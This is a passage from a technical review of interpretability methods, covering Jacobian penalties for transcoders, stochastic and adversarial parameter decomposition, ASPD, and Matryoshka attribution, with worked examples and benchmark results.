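With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the feature's output at $p$ is exactly right, but its Jacobian differs from the network's. For the first three coordinates, the two Jacobians are

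$$J_{\text{MLP}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{feature}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians, which is 6 here. Changing $\lambda$ can reduce it to 2 but no further, because one feature always moves the three outputs together. Computing full Jacobians during training would take a lot of compute, so he proposes comparing $J_{\text{MLP}}v$ with $J_{\text{Transcoder}}v$ for random vectors $v$. In effect, this tests whether a small change to the layer's input in a random direction changes both outputs in the same way. The penalty removed the memorizing feature, though some of the remaining features still differed slightly from the network's.

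Olah describes the work as very preliminary and the penalty as one possible direction. A transcoder could reduce the penalty artificially by using features that have large weights but are barely active, since these change the Jacobian without adding much to the output. Matching the network's Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable. If a network spreads each feature over several neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian will contain small interference terms that an interpretable substitute should leave out.

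Training with this penalty tests only tiny changes around the training inputs, whereas ablating a feature is usually a large change. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $x$ have the same value and slope at every positive input, so training on positive inputs can't distinguish them, but they differ when an intervention makes $x$ negative. Passing this test therefore shows only that the mechanisms agree near the training inputs.

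In principle, a similar penalty could also expose the lookup table in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which leaves out how the second layer depends on the first. Olah's experiment has only one layer, so it doesn't test this case.

### Training on the removal of unused weights

Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into parts, so it doesn't need a substitute architecture. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (Braun and colleagues, 2025), was hard to scale. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that needs less compute and learns which interventions should leave the model's output unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a complete language model.

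The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices $U_cV_c^{T}$, plus a remainder that training keeps small. Each simple matrix reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. A separate network looks at the model's activations and assigns every part a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. Training then runs the model with altered weights,

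$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^{T},\qquad m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le1 .$$

A part with $g_c=1$ is always kept, while a part with $g_c=0$ can have any strength from 0 to 1. The stochastic version draws each $r_c$ at random. One term of the loss penalizes changes in the model's output, and another penalizes high importances.

So the output has to stay the same when any combination of unused parts is removed, in whole or in part, which is a stronger requirement than staying the same when all of them are removed at once. Suppose two parts add 3 and −3 to a logit. Removing only one changes the logit, even though removing both does not, so training has to mark both as important.

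The requirement also rules out a lookup table. Such a decomposition would have a separate part for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, plus a final part that makes them all sum to the original weights. Keeping only the part for a given text would reproduce the output perfectly, but when training leaves a random selection of the other parts switched on, they interfere. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition has to pass this test if explanations of single texts are to add up to an explanation of the model.

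Backups are harder to handle. If $y=\max(a,b)$ with $a=b=1$, removing either input alone leaves $y$ unchanged, but removing both changes it. Training therefore has to mark at least one input as important, but it also favours small importances, which encourages marking only one. The resulting list is enough to reproduce the output but omits the backup, which could also have produced it.

Random removal can miss serious failures. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each have a tiny effect on a logit, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. Random strengths typically shift the logit by about 0.3, but removing only the negative parts raises it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after stochastic training alone, carefully chosen removals could make the output worse than random. They therefore added adversarial training, in which an optimizer searches for the strengths $r_c$ that do the most damage.

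Requiring a decomposition to pass under every possible removal would be too strict, because an adversary could exploit harmless noise, as in this example. In their tests, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same removal strengths for every text in a batch, so that it has to find systematic faults.

### How well does the decomposed model survive?

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and on average, 205 of them were important at any one token. The original model's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random removals and to 2.94 when only the important parts remained. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

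The results were worse under adversarial removal. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model's output by the number of search steps the adversary was allowed.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Training and testing use the same kind of intervention, but the test uses a stronger adversary. Training keeps one set of adversarial strengths and improves it by three steps per batch, while the test starts again on each batch and takes at least 20 steps. The decomposition therefore passes against a weak adversary but not a strong one. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how much a faithful decomposition needs.

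Even a perfect pass would show only that the important parts are sufficient. Training never removes a part with an importance of 1, so a decomposition that marked every part as important would pass trivially. Only the penalty on importance discourages this.

Passing an intervention test also doesn't validate the pathways between parts. Bushnaq and colleagues draw these pathways using gradients, which they say can underestimate effects through a saturated softmax. They also note that their graphs track influence but can't compute the model's output.

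Editing an important part is an intervention that differs more from the training. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one part writes so that the model would put an "o" in emoticons. They chose emoticons because a few parts seemed to deal only with them. Even so, ordinary fine-tuning gave better results than the edit.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the stochastic version to a toy model with induction heads and recovered the expected two-step circuit. They also found parts of GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

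### Larger models without ablation training

Cao and colleagues reached larger models by dropping the ablation losses. Their method, ASPD, learns features of the residual stream and assigns each feature one part of a weight matrix. That part is active only when its feature is. ASPD trains the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output, so the learning signal doesn't have to pass back through the rest of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues rejected this weaker requirement because it always turns inactive parts completely off and never tests the output with some of them left fully or partly on.

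They decomposed one matrix in each of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-2 small. To test the parts, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and used attribution patching to find the parts with the largest effects on a chosen feature. They subtracted these parts from the weights and measured how much the chosen feature changed relative to other features. The table shows this selectivity relative to removing the same number of random parts, which would score 1.

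| Model | ASPD | Adversarial decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.7 | 0.9 |

The method trained without ablation losses did better on this removal test than the method trained with them. This is less surprising given that the two kinds of removal differ. Adversarial training makes it harmless to remove *unused* parts, while Cao and colleagues remove *used* parts and test whether the effect is selective. Their test is also fairly independent of ASPD's training, since it subtracts each part at every token, including tokens where the part's gate was off. But it measures features directly at the matrix's output and doesn't show how removal affects the model's answer. Cao and colleagues also trained the adversarial decompositions themselves, on models far larger than the one for which Bushnaq and colleagues developed the method.

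Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and searched for the IOI circuit. In S-inhibition head 8.6, they found one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix that together seemed to direct the head's attention. Removing this pair from the weights greatly reduced attention to the expected token. They ranked the links between parts by how often the parts were active together and how well their directions matched, and tested only some of the links by intervention.

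### Matryoshka attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, leave the components as they are and train only their attribution scores. Each training step uses an original prompt and an altered one, and draws a random number $k$ of components to keep. The score $s_H$ of component $H$ determines how much of its own value it keeps:

$$\alpha_H=\sigma(s_H+c_k),\qquad\sum_H\alpha_H=k .$$

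Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and the constant $c_k$ makes the shares add up to $k$. The rest of the component's value comes from the altered prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer a higher probability than the alternative.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For $k=1$ they keep 71%, 25% and 4% of their own values, and for $k=2$ they keep 96%, 75% and 29%. No component keeps less as $k$ grows, so the circuits are nested, and a single set of scores gives circuits of every size.

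After one step of plain gradient descent, the scores are equivalent on average to a form of integrated gradients. Further steps can correct for interactions between components, because each component's gradient comes from runs in which many others have also changed.

On the MIB benchmark, the method ranked first with an average circuit performance ratio of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark replaces components completely instead of blending them and uses a secret set of test prompts. Otherwise, it closely resembles the method's training, which also replaces everything outside a circuit with values from altered prompts and rewards a large logit difference.

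A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the correct answer much more strongly than the model does. They can achieve this by leaving out components that oppose the answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. A high score therefore shows that the selected components can produce the answer when the rest are replaced, but not that they reproduce the model's behaviour. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which examines models trained to have few nonzero weights, similarly warns that searching only for small circuits that perform well can produce misleading explanations.

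Arora, Acharya and colleagues also measured how often circuits of different sizes still prefer the correct answer, a measure that gives small circuits more weight and doesn't reward an exaggerated logit difference. Their method beat integrated gradients for some types of component and was close behind for others. With more training on small values of $k$, it outperformed integrated gradients. The rankings also transferred between some related tasks, such as addition and subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B, which is better evidence than transfer to new prompts for the same task.

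The scores don't predict the size of a component's effect. Adding 10 to every score leaves every circuit unchanged, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that removing the component would lower the logit difference by 2. The method learns which components to keep, but one still has to measure the effect of each.
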